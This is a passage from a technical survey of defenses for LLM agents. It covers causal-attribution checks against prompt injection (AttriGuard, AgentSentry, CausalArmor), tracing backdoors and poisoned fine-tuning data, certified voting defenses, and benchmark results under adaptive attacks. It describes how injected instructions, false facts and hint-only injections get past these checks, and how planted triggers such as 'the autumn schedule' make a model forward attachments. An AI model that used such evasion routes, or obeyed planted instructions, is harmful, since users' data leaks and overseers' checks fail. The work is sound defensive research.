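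He and colleagues use the same rewritten text for all proposed calls. Removing only the words responsible for a particular call would require already knowing its cause, which the test is meant to determine.

The rewriting removes content as well as changing the tone. At the second level, the language model is prompted to delete anything described as a message from someone to the AI assistant. Two of the four attacks in the main tests pose as such a message. AttriGuard therefore includes a content filter of the older kind, and some of its success against these attacks may come from that filter.

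AttriGuard blocks the proposed call if the second run does not use the same tool. If the second run uses the same tool with the same arguments, apart from formatting, AttriGuard allows the call. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the proposed call still fits the user's task. This model should accept a summary with slightly different wording but reject one addressed to a stranger when the second run addressed it to Dana. AttriGuard prompts it to treat every call in the second run as safe, so an injection that survives the rewriting would also mislead it. After blocking a call, AttriGuard returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent continues.

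Whether a call survives is only a rough guide to its control effect. He et al. set the models to choose the most likely output, so a call survives roughly when it remains the most likely output. A call whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.6 would survive, while one that falls from 0.6 to 0.4 might not, even though the first has the larger control effect (0.50 compared with 0.41).

They tested variants of AttriGuard on GPT-4.1-mini against an attack that poses as a message from the user and lists the available tools:

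| Variant | Benign utility | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First level of rewriting | 76.47% | 69.57% | 12.17% |
| Second level (default) | 70.59% | 66.96% | 0% |
| Third level | 67.65% | 67.39% | 0% |
| Default, but arguments must match exactly | 64.71% | 63.04% | 0% |
| Agent works only from the rewritten text | 61.76% | 54.35% | 0% |

The percentages fit a test with 34 harmless tasks and 230 attacks. With those counts, benign utility at the second and third levels differs by one task, and 12.17% is 28 successful attacks.

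In the last row, giving the agent only rewritten text also stopped every attack, without comparing any calls. The comparison lets the agent work from the original text, with its full detail, and use the rewritten version only as a check. In this experiment, attribution made the agent more useful but wasn't needed to stop the attacks.

He et al. state that AttriGuard is not provably robust. Unlike in CaMeL, the agent still reads outside text while it plans. They also do not claim that each level of rewriting always reduces the text's influence, and the rewriting model could fail to follow its instructions. Longer tasks increase the risk of false alarms because every legitimate call has to pass a separate test.

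### Four runs at each step

An injected instruction may enter the prompt several steps before it affects a call. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs a test each time a tool returns a result, before the agent acts on it. The test runs the agent's model on up to four versions of the prompt, which combine either the user's request or a fixed probe with either the original result or a cleaned one. The software does not execute the calls from these runs.

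The probe has the model look for text that tries to control the agent, quote it, and give the action it would lead to. The software deletes the quoted words to make the cleaned version. It then calculates two scores:

*S*ᴸ = *p*(pending call | request, original) − *p*(pending call | request, cleaned)

*S*ᴹ = *p*(probe's call | probe, original) − *p*(probe's call | probe, cleaned)

With one run of each version, a score is 1 if the call disappears after cleaning and 0 if it remains. If the agent tries to forward the contract and both scores are 1, AgentSentry raises an alarm. The agent then continues from the cleaned text and can still finish the summary.

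In one of the paper's examples, the user wants to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to read the user's email, forward it to the attacker and delete the sent message. The probe finds this instruction at the first step, but the agent's first two calls only look up a contact and create the event, and both remain after the cleaning. At the third step, the agent tries to read the unread email. This call disappears after the cleaning, so AgentSentry withholds it, and the agent completes the lunch event.

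Two further rules cover slower attacks. One raises an alarm if the pending call matches an action that the probe recently produced. The other raises an alarm if, over three steps, dependence on the user's request weakens or evidence of outside control grows. Since the scores are only 0 or 1, a single change can trigger this second rule.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on three models using AgentDojo. None of the 949 attacks succeeded on any model, and AgentSentry intervened in 2% to 5% of the 97 harmless tasks. The results depend heavily on the probe. Replacing it with a weaker prompt raised attack success from zero to about 20% in a set of 560 attacks on office tasks. If the model cannot find and quote the instruction, the software has nothing to delete and the runs will not differ.

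AgentSentry thus relies on a language model to find the injection, as PromptArmor does, and uses the causal test to decide when to act on what the model finds. In a separate test, cleaning the text whenever the probe reported something was about as secure, but it interfered with 21 of 36 harmless tasks, compared with 6 of 36 when cleaning depended on the causal test. Attribution mainly preserves usefulness, as it does in AttriGuard. The agent completed 92% of the office tasks when it continued from cleaned text after an alarm, but only 55% when AgentSentry stopped the tasks at the first alarm.

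Longer attacks were harder to stop. Zhang and colleagues built 96 in which the instruction had to persist through up to 24 pieces of outside material, and 11 succeeded against AgentSentry. In 48 of the attacks, the attacker tried to make the agent collect more information than the user wanted and include it in an authorized message, without changing the recipient. Seven of these succeeded with the full AgentSentry, and 43 succeeded when the researchers switched off the trend rule.

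### Influence and authority

Removing instructions does not protect an agent from false facts. If an attacker has put their own address in Dana's contact record, there is no command to delete, and the agent will send the summary to the attacker while following the user's request. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks designed against AgentSentry's mechanism. Nineteen worked on the undefended agent, and two of those also worked with the defense. Both supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact, which influenced the call in the same way a genuine contact record would have.

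Ahad and colleagues studied the opposite error, in which a legitimate fact makes an authorized action look like an attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. In one version the user types Alice's account number, and in another the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The user has authorized the same transfer in both. But removing the tool's result in the second version also removes the account number, so the model can hardly produce the same call. The leave-one-out score correctly shows that the tool's result was necessary, but it doesn't show that the user chose Alice as the recipient.

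They built 24 matched cases of this kind, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack. No code for CausalArmor was available, so they reconstructed its score from the paper and computed it with two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. They subtracted the outside text's score from the request's score, and a lower difference suggests an attack more strongly. Moving the required value from the user's request to the tool's result lowered the difference in all 24 cases with both models, by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. At *τ* = 0, this harmless change caused a false alarm in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

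The score was still of some use for detecting attacks. It was lower on average when the researchers changed the recipient from Alice to an unauthorized one, Mallory, than for the authorized transfer that used the tool. But the difference was only about 0.5, smaller than the effect of moving the account number. With the threshold low enough to avoid all false alarms in the test, the score caught 25% of unauthorized actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

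This test is small and artificial. The researchers chose cases in which they could change one value without affecting anything else, and they supplied the unauthorized actions themselves instead of using ones produced by an attack. The test shows that the score can fail to distinguish influence from authority, but not how often this happens in practice. The reconstruction may also differ from the original software in ways that affect the result.

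Other evidence suggests the problem is common, at least on AgentDojo. Ahad and colleagues examined 29 privileged decisions in harmless tasks. The user's request outweighed the tool results in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the needed value, but in only 17% where the agent had to find it. Zhang and colleagues found that CausalArmor intervened in 45% to 66% of the harmless tasks they tested, depending on the model. AttriGuard intervened in 21% to 26%.

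A false alarm from CausalArmor doesn't necessarily ruin a task, because the software cleans the text instead of blocking the transfer. If the cleaning leaves Alice's account number intact, the transfer is only delayed. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, benign utility was 4 to 17 percentage points lower with CausalArmor than without a defense, so the cleaning or the second attempt apparently did some harm.

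AttriGuard should handle the account number better, since its rewriting keeps facts. Ahad and colleagues ran its check 240 times on authorized actions and 240 times on unauthorized ones from the same 24 cases. It blocked 47.1% of the authorized actions and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 36 percentage points fewer unauthorized actions blocked to 15 points more, so the test does not show that AttriGuard blocks authorized actions more often in general, and it gives no evidence that AttriGuard blocks unauthorized ones more often.

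The three-step comparison explains much of this result. Of the 240 unauthorized calls, 138 exactly matched a call in the second run and therefore passed automatically, compared with only 70 authorized calls. The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorized calls that reached it and 66% of the authorized ones, but fewer unauthorized calls reached it. Ahad and colleagues do not establish why the second run reproduced the unauthorized calls so often.

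### After a call is blocked

AttriGuard did much better when Ahad and colleagues let an agent carry out complete tasks. They ran 14 of the benchmark's tasks five times each under every condition. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorized result occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the defense and 2 of 70 with it. The agent achieved what the user had authorized in 38 runs without the defense and 47 with it, although this improvement could be due to chance.

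The outcome depended on what the agent did after a block. In the runs with conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized calls, and the agent went on to complete the authorized action in 12 of those cases. AttriGuard also blocked nine authorized calls, and the agent did not recover from any of those blocks.

These experiments also exposed a bug in the tested version of AttriGuard. After it blocked every call in a batch and returned only empty results, it sometimes let the next batch through without a check. Across all the defended runs, 18 of 168 privileged calls went unchecked in this way. Two of them produced the unauthorized result, which appears to account for both successful attacks. A small code change restored the check, so the flaw was in the implementation, not in causal testing itself.

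### When the user delegates the decision

Users sometimes deliberately give outside text authority over an action, as with the to-do list that He and colleagues place outside AttriGuard's scope. They exclude such a case only if the user lets the text fully determine the action, or a critical argument such as the recipient, and the attacker's goal is that same action or argument. Excluding these cases and text-only attacks removed 4 of AgentDojo's 96 user tasks and 62 of its 944 attack cases.

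AttriGuard still covers partial delegation. Suppose a user tells the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page's author may legitimately determine which of the two gets the email, but any text that makes the agent email Carol is an attack.

Many requests lie between these examples. When He and colleagues searched for attacks designed to defeat AttriGuard, all the successful ones aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The search removed the command and left only a hint that the site had more detailed information. The agent treated the visit as a reasonable part of its research, and it did so again in the second run because there was no command for the rewriting to weaken. He and colleagues consider the attribution correct in these cases because the user's task could plausibly include the visit, but the attacker still succeeded.

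Ahad and colleagues recommend checking authority separately from influence. For the transfer, software could record that the user chose Alice and verify that the account belongs to her, whichever source supplied the number. Instead of blocking a flagged call, the software could ask the user to confirm it, as He and colleagues suggest. The confirmation would need to show the account holder's name, because few users could tell Alice's account number from Mallory's.

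## Tracing harmful behavior back to training examples

An agent can forward a contract even when its prompt contains nothing hostile. If the email assistant learned from the supplier's planted conversations to forward attachments whenever a message mentions "the autumn schedule", a colleague's innocent question about the schedule will make it do so. A test of the prompt would correctly identify the question as the cause of the call, but the fault is in the training data. The developer can use training-data attribution to look for the planted conversations, then remove them and retrain the model.

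### The influence function

The most direct way to measure an example's contribution is to retrain the model without it, which for 5,000 examples means training the model 5,000 times. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the standard derivation. Let *L*(*z*) be the loss on a training example *z*, meaning the negative log-probability of its response. Training stops at weights where the average loss is lowest. If *z* then counts for slightly more, by an amount *ε*, the lowest point moves by about −*ε* *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*). The effect of this shift on the log-probability of a bad output *z*\* is *ε* times

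Influence(*z*) = ∇*L*(*z*\*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The last factor, the training gradient, gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. *H* is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss rises when the weights move. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, shrinks the push in directions where the rest of the training data makes the loss rise sharply, but one example can move the weights a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The test gradient ∇*L*(*z*\*) converts this movement into a change in the log-probability of the bad output. With *n* training examples, deleting *z* should lower that log-probability by the influence divided by *n*.

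The Hessian of a model with seven billion weights has about 49 quintillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. EK-FAC is a widely used method for approximating it. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) omits the Hessian because the estimate can be unstable, and compares the two gradients by cosine similarity. Representation similarity compares the model's hidden states for the two texts, without using gradients or the Hessian.

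These simplifications can change the ranking. For example, a hypothetical model has two weights, and its *H* has 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The bad output has the gradient (2, 1) and the hidden state (1, 1).

| Training example | Gradient | Hidden state | Influence | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine | Hidden-state cosine |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted conversation | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
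| Ordinary email | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Long, unusual text | (4, −1) | (3, −1) | 1.0 | 7 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The influence of the planted conversation is 2 × 1/4 + 1 × 2 = 2.5, the highest of the three. Without the Hessian, the dot product ranks the long text first because that text has the longest gradient. Cosine similarity ignores gradient length and ranks the ordinary email first. Hidden states correctly rank the planted conversation first in this example, but they measure only how similar the model's representations of two texts are, so a harmless conversation about the autumn schedule might score as high as a planted one.

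Length can also mislead in the opposite direction. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, show that in linear regression the influence of example *i* on example *j* becomes

(1/*n*) *εᵢεⱼ* *xᵢ*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *xⱼ*

where *εᵢ* and *εⱼ* are the errors on the two examples, *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are their inputs, and Σ is the covariance of the inputs. If a model has learned a planted example almost perfectly, its error is close to zero and so is its influence, even if that example taught the model the behavior.

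In an image experiment in *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Hammoudeh (2023) mixed 150 handwritten digits into 10,000 ordinary training photographs and then tried to trace the model's prediction for a new digit back to them. Existing influence estimators consistently failed to rank the training digits highly. The model's loss on the digits was generally several orders of magnitude smaller than on the photographs, which made their gradients tiny. Correcting for gradient size improved the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 25 times.

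All of these scores require white-box access, but the method in *DAUNCE* can avoid it. It fine-tunes many copies of the model on random subsets of the data and measures whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together across the copies. Pan, Ye and colleagues also tried this on OpenAI's models, where the evidence is qualitative case studies. The developer still needs the training examples, which a company would have if it fine-tuned a rented model on the supplier's conversations.

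### Harmless words in harmful examples

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, presented DABUF, a method that uses gradient similarity to clean training data. The developer supplies examples of unsafe behavior, and DABUF ranks the training data by similarity to them. The developer then deletes the highest-ranked data and retrains the model. DABUF needs only a few examples of whatever problem has come up, whereas a moderation classifier such as Llama Guard needs a large labelled training set and a fixed list of hazards.

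Harmful behavior is hard to trace to training examples because a harmful text consists mostly of harmless words. A phishing email has a greeting, an invoice number, a polite closing and perhaps one deceptive sentence. Its gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so the ordinary business language can outweigh the deceptive sentence.

Suppose the first component of a gradient reflects deception and the second reflects business style. The target phishing email has the gradient (2, 8), an honest invoice reminder in the training data has (0, 10), and a crude scam has (5, 5). The cosine similarity to the target is 0.97 for the reminder and 0.86 for the scam, so the developer would delete the honest reminder first. Shrinking the business component of all three to a tenth of its value would change the similarities to 0.37 and 0.96, and the scam would rank first. But this correction requires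 knowing which component is harmless, and a real gradient has millions of unlabeled components.

For jailbreak data, where long answers mix safe and unsafe content, DABUF worked around the problem by using a small set of human-checked unsafe training examples as targets instead of the model's own outputs. The version published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, distinguishes critical tokens, which make a text unsafe, from neutral ones, such as stop words and innocent facts. It removes the noise that neutral tokens add to both the targets and the training examples, and it does this for hidden states as well as gradients.

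Both versions cover two tasks, finding jailbreak examples and gender bias. Pan, Shi and colleagues reported that DABUF improved on the best earlier detectors by up to 7.5% in the area under the precision-recall curve for jailbreak data and by 44.1% for gender bias. The larger gain on bias is plausible, because a moderation classifier's hazard list may not include bias. The ICML version also reports better detection than leading methods, most of which rely on moderation classifiers, and a significant improvement over attribution without denoising.

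The jailbreak examples were rare, with only 97 among about 41,800 (0.23%) in one mixture, so ranking them near the top is impressive. The evidence on retraining is weaker. Models trained on the filtered data were safer, but Pan, Shi and colleagues measured attack success on test sets of only 30 and 20 prompts, where a single prompt changes the result by 3.3 or 5 percentage points.

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for data attribution, includes a similar retraining experiment. Removing the 30 examples ranked highest by LESS improved safety more than removing the 30 ranked highest by the moderation model WildGuard, in at least one of the benchmark's two settings. LESS computes gradient similarity on LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that developers often train instead of the whole model.

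### Representation gradient tracing

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, argue that gradients with respect to the weights are the wrong signal for tracing harmful behavior to training examples. Each example's effect is spread over billions of weights, which makes these gradients noisy. Their method, representation gradient tracing (RepT), uses gradients with respect to the hidden states instead.

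RepT first selects a layer. It measures how similar each layer's hidden states are to those of the layer before and chooses the point where the similarity is lowest, or the last layer if there is no clear minimum. For each training example and for the bad output, it then joins two vectors into a signature:

*h*(*z*) = [hidden state at the last prompt token, gradient at the first response token]

The hidden state summarizes the prompt just before the model answers. The gradient shows how the model's representation would have to change to begin the given response. The influence score is the cosine similarity between the two signatures. (As written, the formula does not put the two vectors on a common scale. If the hidden state is much longer than the gradient, the score mostly measures how similar the prompts are.)

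In the main test, 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. One set of poisoned examples taught the model to answer harmful requests, and another installed a backdoor. The attacks worked on all three models. The backdoor succeeded more than 99% of the time in the poisoned models and never in models trained on clean data. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve across the models, for which random ranking would score about 0.05.

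| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Influence function | 0.09–0.22 | 0.04–0.06 |
| TracIn (gradient dot product) | 0.12–0.26 | 0.05–0.07 |
| LESS (gradient cosine) | 0.59–0.73 | 0.05–0.11 |
| RepT | 0.997–1.000 | 1.000 |

The weight-gradient methods did little better than chance on the backdoor, while RepT ranked almost every poisoned example above the clean ones. But this may have been an easy test for a similarity search. If all the backdoor examples share one trigger and lead to the same kind of response, their signatures will be nearly identical. The table also doesn't show whether the gradient half of RepT's signature adds anything to representation similarity alone, because the other methods all use weight gradients. A backdoor with varied triggers and response openings would be a more informative test.

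Kachler and colleagues found the opposite order on a different task. They hid 66 toxic examples in each of two pools of 10,000 and ranked the examples in each pool with Pythia-1B, a small open model. LESS scored 0.66 and 0.76, a simpler gradient similarity method scored 0.63 and 0.69, and representation similarity scored 0.40 and 0.42. Representation similarity is simpler than RepT, and the toxic examples were rarer and probably more varied than a set built around one trigger, but the result still makes it hard to accept that hidden states are better than gradients in general.

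RepT can also score each token of a suspicious training example by comparing the gradient at that token with the sum of the gradients over the bad response. In another experiment, Li and colleagues planted false facts about chemistry and geography, and token scores could identify the false word in a long article. However, they treat the gradient at prompt tokens as typically zero, so the method seems less suited to finding a trigger that appears only in the prompt.

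### Whether the scores identify causes

A method that finds planted examples may still fail to predict how a model would behave without them. Another 2025 paper by Li et al., *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reported that influence functions consistently performed poorly, and Kachler and colleagues note that it attributes this partly to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian. A better approximation would not remove the other objection, which Li and colleagues repeat in presenting RepT, that a change to an individual weight has no clear connection with a particular piece of knowledge or behavior.

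Attribution methods disagree about which training examples matter. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 of them on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods relied on gradients, internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Their rankings agreed moderately when they used the same kind of information, but little when they used different kinds. This pattern hardly changed from model to model, so it probably reflects real differences between the methods.

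The disagreement between methods matters less for some uses than for others. When Schoenegger and Roth compared training examples in pairs, one method's scores could often predict which example another method would rank higher. Several methods may therefore give a developer a useful list of suspect examples for people to review. A developer who wants to tell the supplier that one particular conversation caused the leak has weaker evidence, because another method may identify a different conversation.

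Retraining is a stronger test than agreement. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and identified seven behaviors, such as bold formatting, a liberal lean and refusal. For each behavior, they removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and retrained. Except for refusal, this generally worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

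One of the behaviors was telling users that their feelings are valid. About 0.2% of the examples contained such a phrase, but removing the top 10% did not make the model say it less often. Most of the behaviors also appeared in a model fine-tuned only on coding problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned a general assistant persona before fine-tuning, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings it out. If so, no small group of fine-tuning examples is responsible, and even an accurate attribution method would not find one. The results are only suggestive, because this was a short project that used a reduced version of the usual training and was published as a forum post.

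The same methods did better when the source was narrow. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice can make a model give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects too. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest:

| Method of choosing examples | Planted examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
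|---|---:|---:|
| None removed | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation similarity | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe (classifier on activations) | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.00% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more planted examples than activation similarity but left about twice as many misaligned answers, so some planted examples probably contributed more to the misalignment than others. The best method used a language model to score the content of the examples, without any attribution. This works well when bad advice is recognizable from the text.

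Attribution is more useful when the damaging examples look harmless. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* reports that ordinary fine-tuning sets often contain examples that weaken a model's safety training without looking harmful. The method identifies the layers most sensitive to safety and uses their representations to find these examples. *Concept Influence*, from the research organization FAR.AI, tested removal on four fine-tuning datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken math. On all four, removing the examples its method ranked highest reduced the model's "evilness", as scored by a language model, more than removing those ranked highest by three other attribution methods.

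Luo and colleagues separated the choice of examples from what the developer does with them. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four open models, aiming to change how often the models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and the effect did not change steadily with the weight.

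They then kept the selected prompts but replaced the responses. Training the model to decline these prompts made it decline more often, and training it to answer them had the opposite effect. The changes were larger and lasted longer than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. A test on safety refusals showed a similar pattern. An influence score describes the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, so it may fail to predict the effect of deleting the example but still identify prompts where new responses have a large effect.

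A developer can also replace the assistant's response in a suspicious conversation with one that leaves the attachment alone. Even if this fixes the fault, it doesn't prove that the original response caused it, because the model also learns from the new response. Rewriting can also fail to change the behavior. When Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from all their training examples, the model used bold text as often as before.

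Deleting training examples is more likely to remove a backdoor than most of these behaviors. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the backdoor never took effect in models trained only on clean data, so deleting every planted conversation and retraining from the original model should remove it. Deleting nearly all of them is less certain to work, since a few remaining examples might be enough to teach the model the trigger.

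### A harmful output has to come first

All these methods start from a target, either an output someone has recognized as harmful or examples of the behavior the developer fears. The company can trace the forwarded attachment only after someone notices it, and ordinary testing is unlikely to set off the trigger. Developers can search without waiting for an incident if they supply known unsafe examples, as in DABUF, but then they have to guess what the attacker planted. A search based on violent or sexual text probably wouldn't find a conversation about forwarding a file.

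Hammoudeh's forensic defense doesn't require anyone to label an output as harmful first. It looks for outputs that depend on an unusually influential group of training examples, and he tested it on speech, text and images. The affected input still has to be among those the software examines, so the defense will miss a trigger that hasn't been used.

Hammoudeh says forensic defenses are meant to reveal an attacker's aims, so that people can stop the attack by means outside the machine learning system. In this case the company might drop the supplier, check everything else it bought from them and warn the supplier's other customers. A certified defense doesn't reveal the attacker's aims, but it limits what a given number of planted examples can do, even if nobody discovers them.

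### Deep partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi's deep partition aggregation is a certified defense against data poisoning. It divides the training data into disjoint parts, trains a separate classifier on each and takes a vote. A fixed rule based only on an example's content, such as a hash, assigns it to a part, so adding an example does not move the others. Training must also be deterministic, so that the same part always produces the same classifier. Each planted example can then affect only one classifier and change at most one vote.

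Suppose a company divides 5,000 labelled emails into 50 parts of about 100, and the 50 classifiers vote 34 to 16 that a message is harmless. In the worst case, every planted example turns a vote for "harmless" into a vote for "hostile", which reduces the lead of 18 by two. After eight such changes the vote is 26 to 24, and "harmless" still wins. A ninth makes it 25 to 25, and the result then depends on how the software breaks ties. The verdict therefore survives eight planted examples whatever the tie rule. In general, a vote of *n*₁ to *n*₂ survives *r* of them if

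*n*₁ − *r* > *n*₂ + *r*

The proof holds for any planted emails and any trigger, and it covers deleted examples as well as added ones. Replacing an email counts as one deletion and one addition, which may affect two different parts, so the guarantee for the same vote covers four replacements. The certificate applies to one message at a time, and as with randomized smoothing, the certified verdict can still be wrong.

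The guarantee covers few planted examples compared with the attacks above. Even when all 50 classifiers agree, the vote is guaranteed to withstand only 24 planted examples, while Li and colleagues planted 250 among 5,000. A guarantee against 250 would require at least 501 classifiers, all in agreement and each trained on about ten emails. Splitting the data into more parts can raise the guarantee, but it leaves each classifier with fewer examples to learn from.

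A spam classifier may still work after training on a fiftieth of the data, because many emails illustrate the same few distinctions. A large generative model would lose much more. It needs a great deal of text to learn facts and skills that may appear in only a few places, and a model whose training data lacks a fact can't vote for it. Each answer would also require running 50 large models.

Voting is harder with free text. Classifiers choose from a short list of labels, but 50 models asked to summarize an inbox will write 50 different summaries, none with a majority. Hammoudeh extends certified voting to numeric predictions by taking their median, but this doesn't work for sentences, which have no median. The models could instead vote on one token at a time, as in RESTA, but the guarantee for a whole summary would then be only as strong as its closest vote, and language models often choose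 among several reasonable next words by narrow margins.

Developers could reduce the loss of ability by starting from one pretrained model and fine-tuning 50 copies on different parts of the supplier's data. The certificate would then cover only the fine-tuning data, not the pretraining data. A backdoor already in the pretrained model would be in all 50 copies, so they could all vote for the attacker's output.

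### New jailbreaks at run time

Filtering training data does not stop a new jailbreak at run time. In the papers on DABUF and its successor, filtering jailbreaks means removing training examples that teach a model to comply with harmful requests, not blocking user prompts. Removing these examples may make the model more likely to refuse, but it adds no check on prompts such as the employee's story about office fraud. The model can write a convincing phishing email because it learned from millions of honest emails, which no developer would want to delete.

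The same limit applies to the instruction that the stranger hid in an email. Deep partition aggregation does not help either, because its certificate covers changes to the training data but not to the email that the classifiers read.

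## How the defenses compare under static and adaptive attacks

Most of the attack success rates so far come from separate experiments with different tasks, models and attackers, so they are a poor guide to which defense is best. He et al. compared AttriGuard with 13 other defenses on AgentDojo, including filters, fine-tuned models, system designs and another causal test. They used static attacks first, then tested some of the defenses against adaptive attacks.

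### Fixed attacks on AgentDojo

He and colleagues excluded cases outside AttriGuard's scope, which left 92 user tasks. They combined these with attackers' goals into 882 pairs and tried four published attack templates on each pair, making 3,528 attacks. Two of the templates are older and blunter, and the other two are written to look like a message from the user. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

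| Defense | Average attack success | Success of the best template | Benign utility | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 16.9% | 33.0% | 57.6% | 42.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.9% | 1.8% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| PromptArmor | 0.5% | 1.0% | 54.3% | 51.6% |
| MELON | 0.3% | 0.8% | 54.3% | 34.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 38.0% | 42.5% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 0% | 67.4% | 52.3% |

Attacks rarely succeed against any of the five defenses, but the agent completes far more tasks with some defenses than with others. With PIGuard, the agent completed only 32 of the 92 harmless tasks, compared with 53 without a defense, even though PIGuard is designed to reduce false alarms. Under attack, the agent completed 13% of the user's tasks with PIGuard, so attacks may fail partly because the agent gets little done. The agent also completed fewer tasks under attack with MELON than with PromptArmor,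 probably because PromptArmor deletes the injection and lets the agent continue.

With AttriGuard, the agent completed 62 harmless tasks, nine more than without a defense. Blocking tool calls shouldn't make an agent more capable. AttriGuard also tells the agent to make all independent calls in the same step, which may have helped, and some of the difference may be chance. IPIGuard, a system design that fixes the order of tool calls in advance, raised the number to 68. He and colleagues found that Gemini often stopped to ask the user for the current time, and that IPIGuard's plan prevented this. Benign utility therefore reflects the whole software around the model as well as the cost of the defense. (IPIGuard let through 3.4% of attacks on average.)

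The results also depend on the model. On Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard and CaMeL again stopped every attack, but MELON let through 10.5% on average, not far below the 15.5% without a defense. With AttriGuard, the agent completed 50 harmless tasks, compared with 55 without a defense, so the gain on Gemini did not recur.

He and colleagues compared fine-tuned models separately, using the developers' released versions. Meta SecAlign, which is based on Llama 3.3 70B, let through 0.8% of the attacks that pose as a message from the user and completed 72 of the 92 harmless tasks. The original Llama completed 55. Most of this improvement apparently has nothing to do with security, because the additional training largely fixed the original model's frequent small formatting errors in tool calls, such as leaving out a closing brace.

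The older StruQ and SecAlign stopped all of these attacks on the smaller Llama 3 8B, but they sharply reduced the number of harmless tasks it completed. The model completed 12 of 34 such tasks without a defense, 6 with StruQ and 8 with SecAlign. AttriGuard's agent completed 11.

AttriGuard did much worse on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, from which He and colleagues sampled 400 attack cases. Average attack success fell from 52% to 17% on Gemini and from 86% to 52% on the open model Qwen3-32B, but only from 44% to 38% on Llama 3.3 70B. He and colleagues explain that this benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even if the user asked for it and AttriGuard was therefore right to allow it. But they say only that such cases are a nontrivial share of the total, so some of the attacks counted as successful may be real failures of the defense.

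### Attacks that adapt to the defense

For the adaptive test, He and colleagues chose 61 of the AgentDojo pairs at random. An automated search program had 200 queries per pair, each a complete run of the agent with a new version of the injected text. The attacker had no access to the model's internals, but knew the user's task, had a description of the defense and could see which calls the defense blocked, which is much more than a stranger sending an email would normally know.

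The table shows attack success on these 61 pairs. Some cells are empty because He et al. tested each model with only AttriGuard and three other defenses.

| Defense | Gemini, fixed attack | Gemini, 200 queries | Gemini, 500 queries | Llama, fixed attack | Llama, 200 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% | 0% | 55.7% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% | 0% | 41.0% |
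| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% | | |
| Meta SecAlign | | | | 1.6% | 24.6% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 0% | 9.8% |

Results against the fixed attacks poorly predicted results against the adaptive attacker. On Gemini, MELON did slightly better than PromptArmor and PIGuard against the four fixed templates but far worse than either against the adaptive attacker.

On Gemini, AttriGuard's attack success rate of 6.6% (4 of 61) has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 16%. PromptArmor's interval is about 20 to 42%, so chance is unlikely to explain AttriGuard's lead. On Llama, AttriGuard's lead over Meta SecAlign is less certain because their intervals, about 5 to 20% and 16 to 37% respectively, overlap slightly.

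MELON and AttriGuard both use counterfactual tests, but MELON did worst on Gemini, so a counterfactual test alone does not make a defense robust. The difference may arise because AttriGuard keeps the user's request in its second run, while MELON leaves it out, or because AttriGuard rewrites the outside text. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed at a plausible-looking website visit, so the same attacker would probably have succeeded more often than 6.6% of the time if more of the 61 pairs had included such a goal. The type of goal may also be why increasing the budget to 500 queries made no difference. Half of the successful attacks on Gemini needed no more than about six queries, and the search never succeeded on the other pairs.

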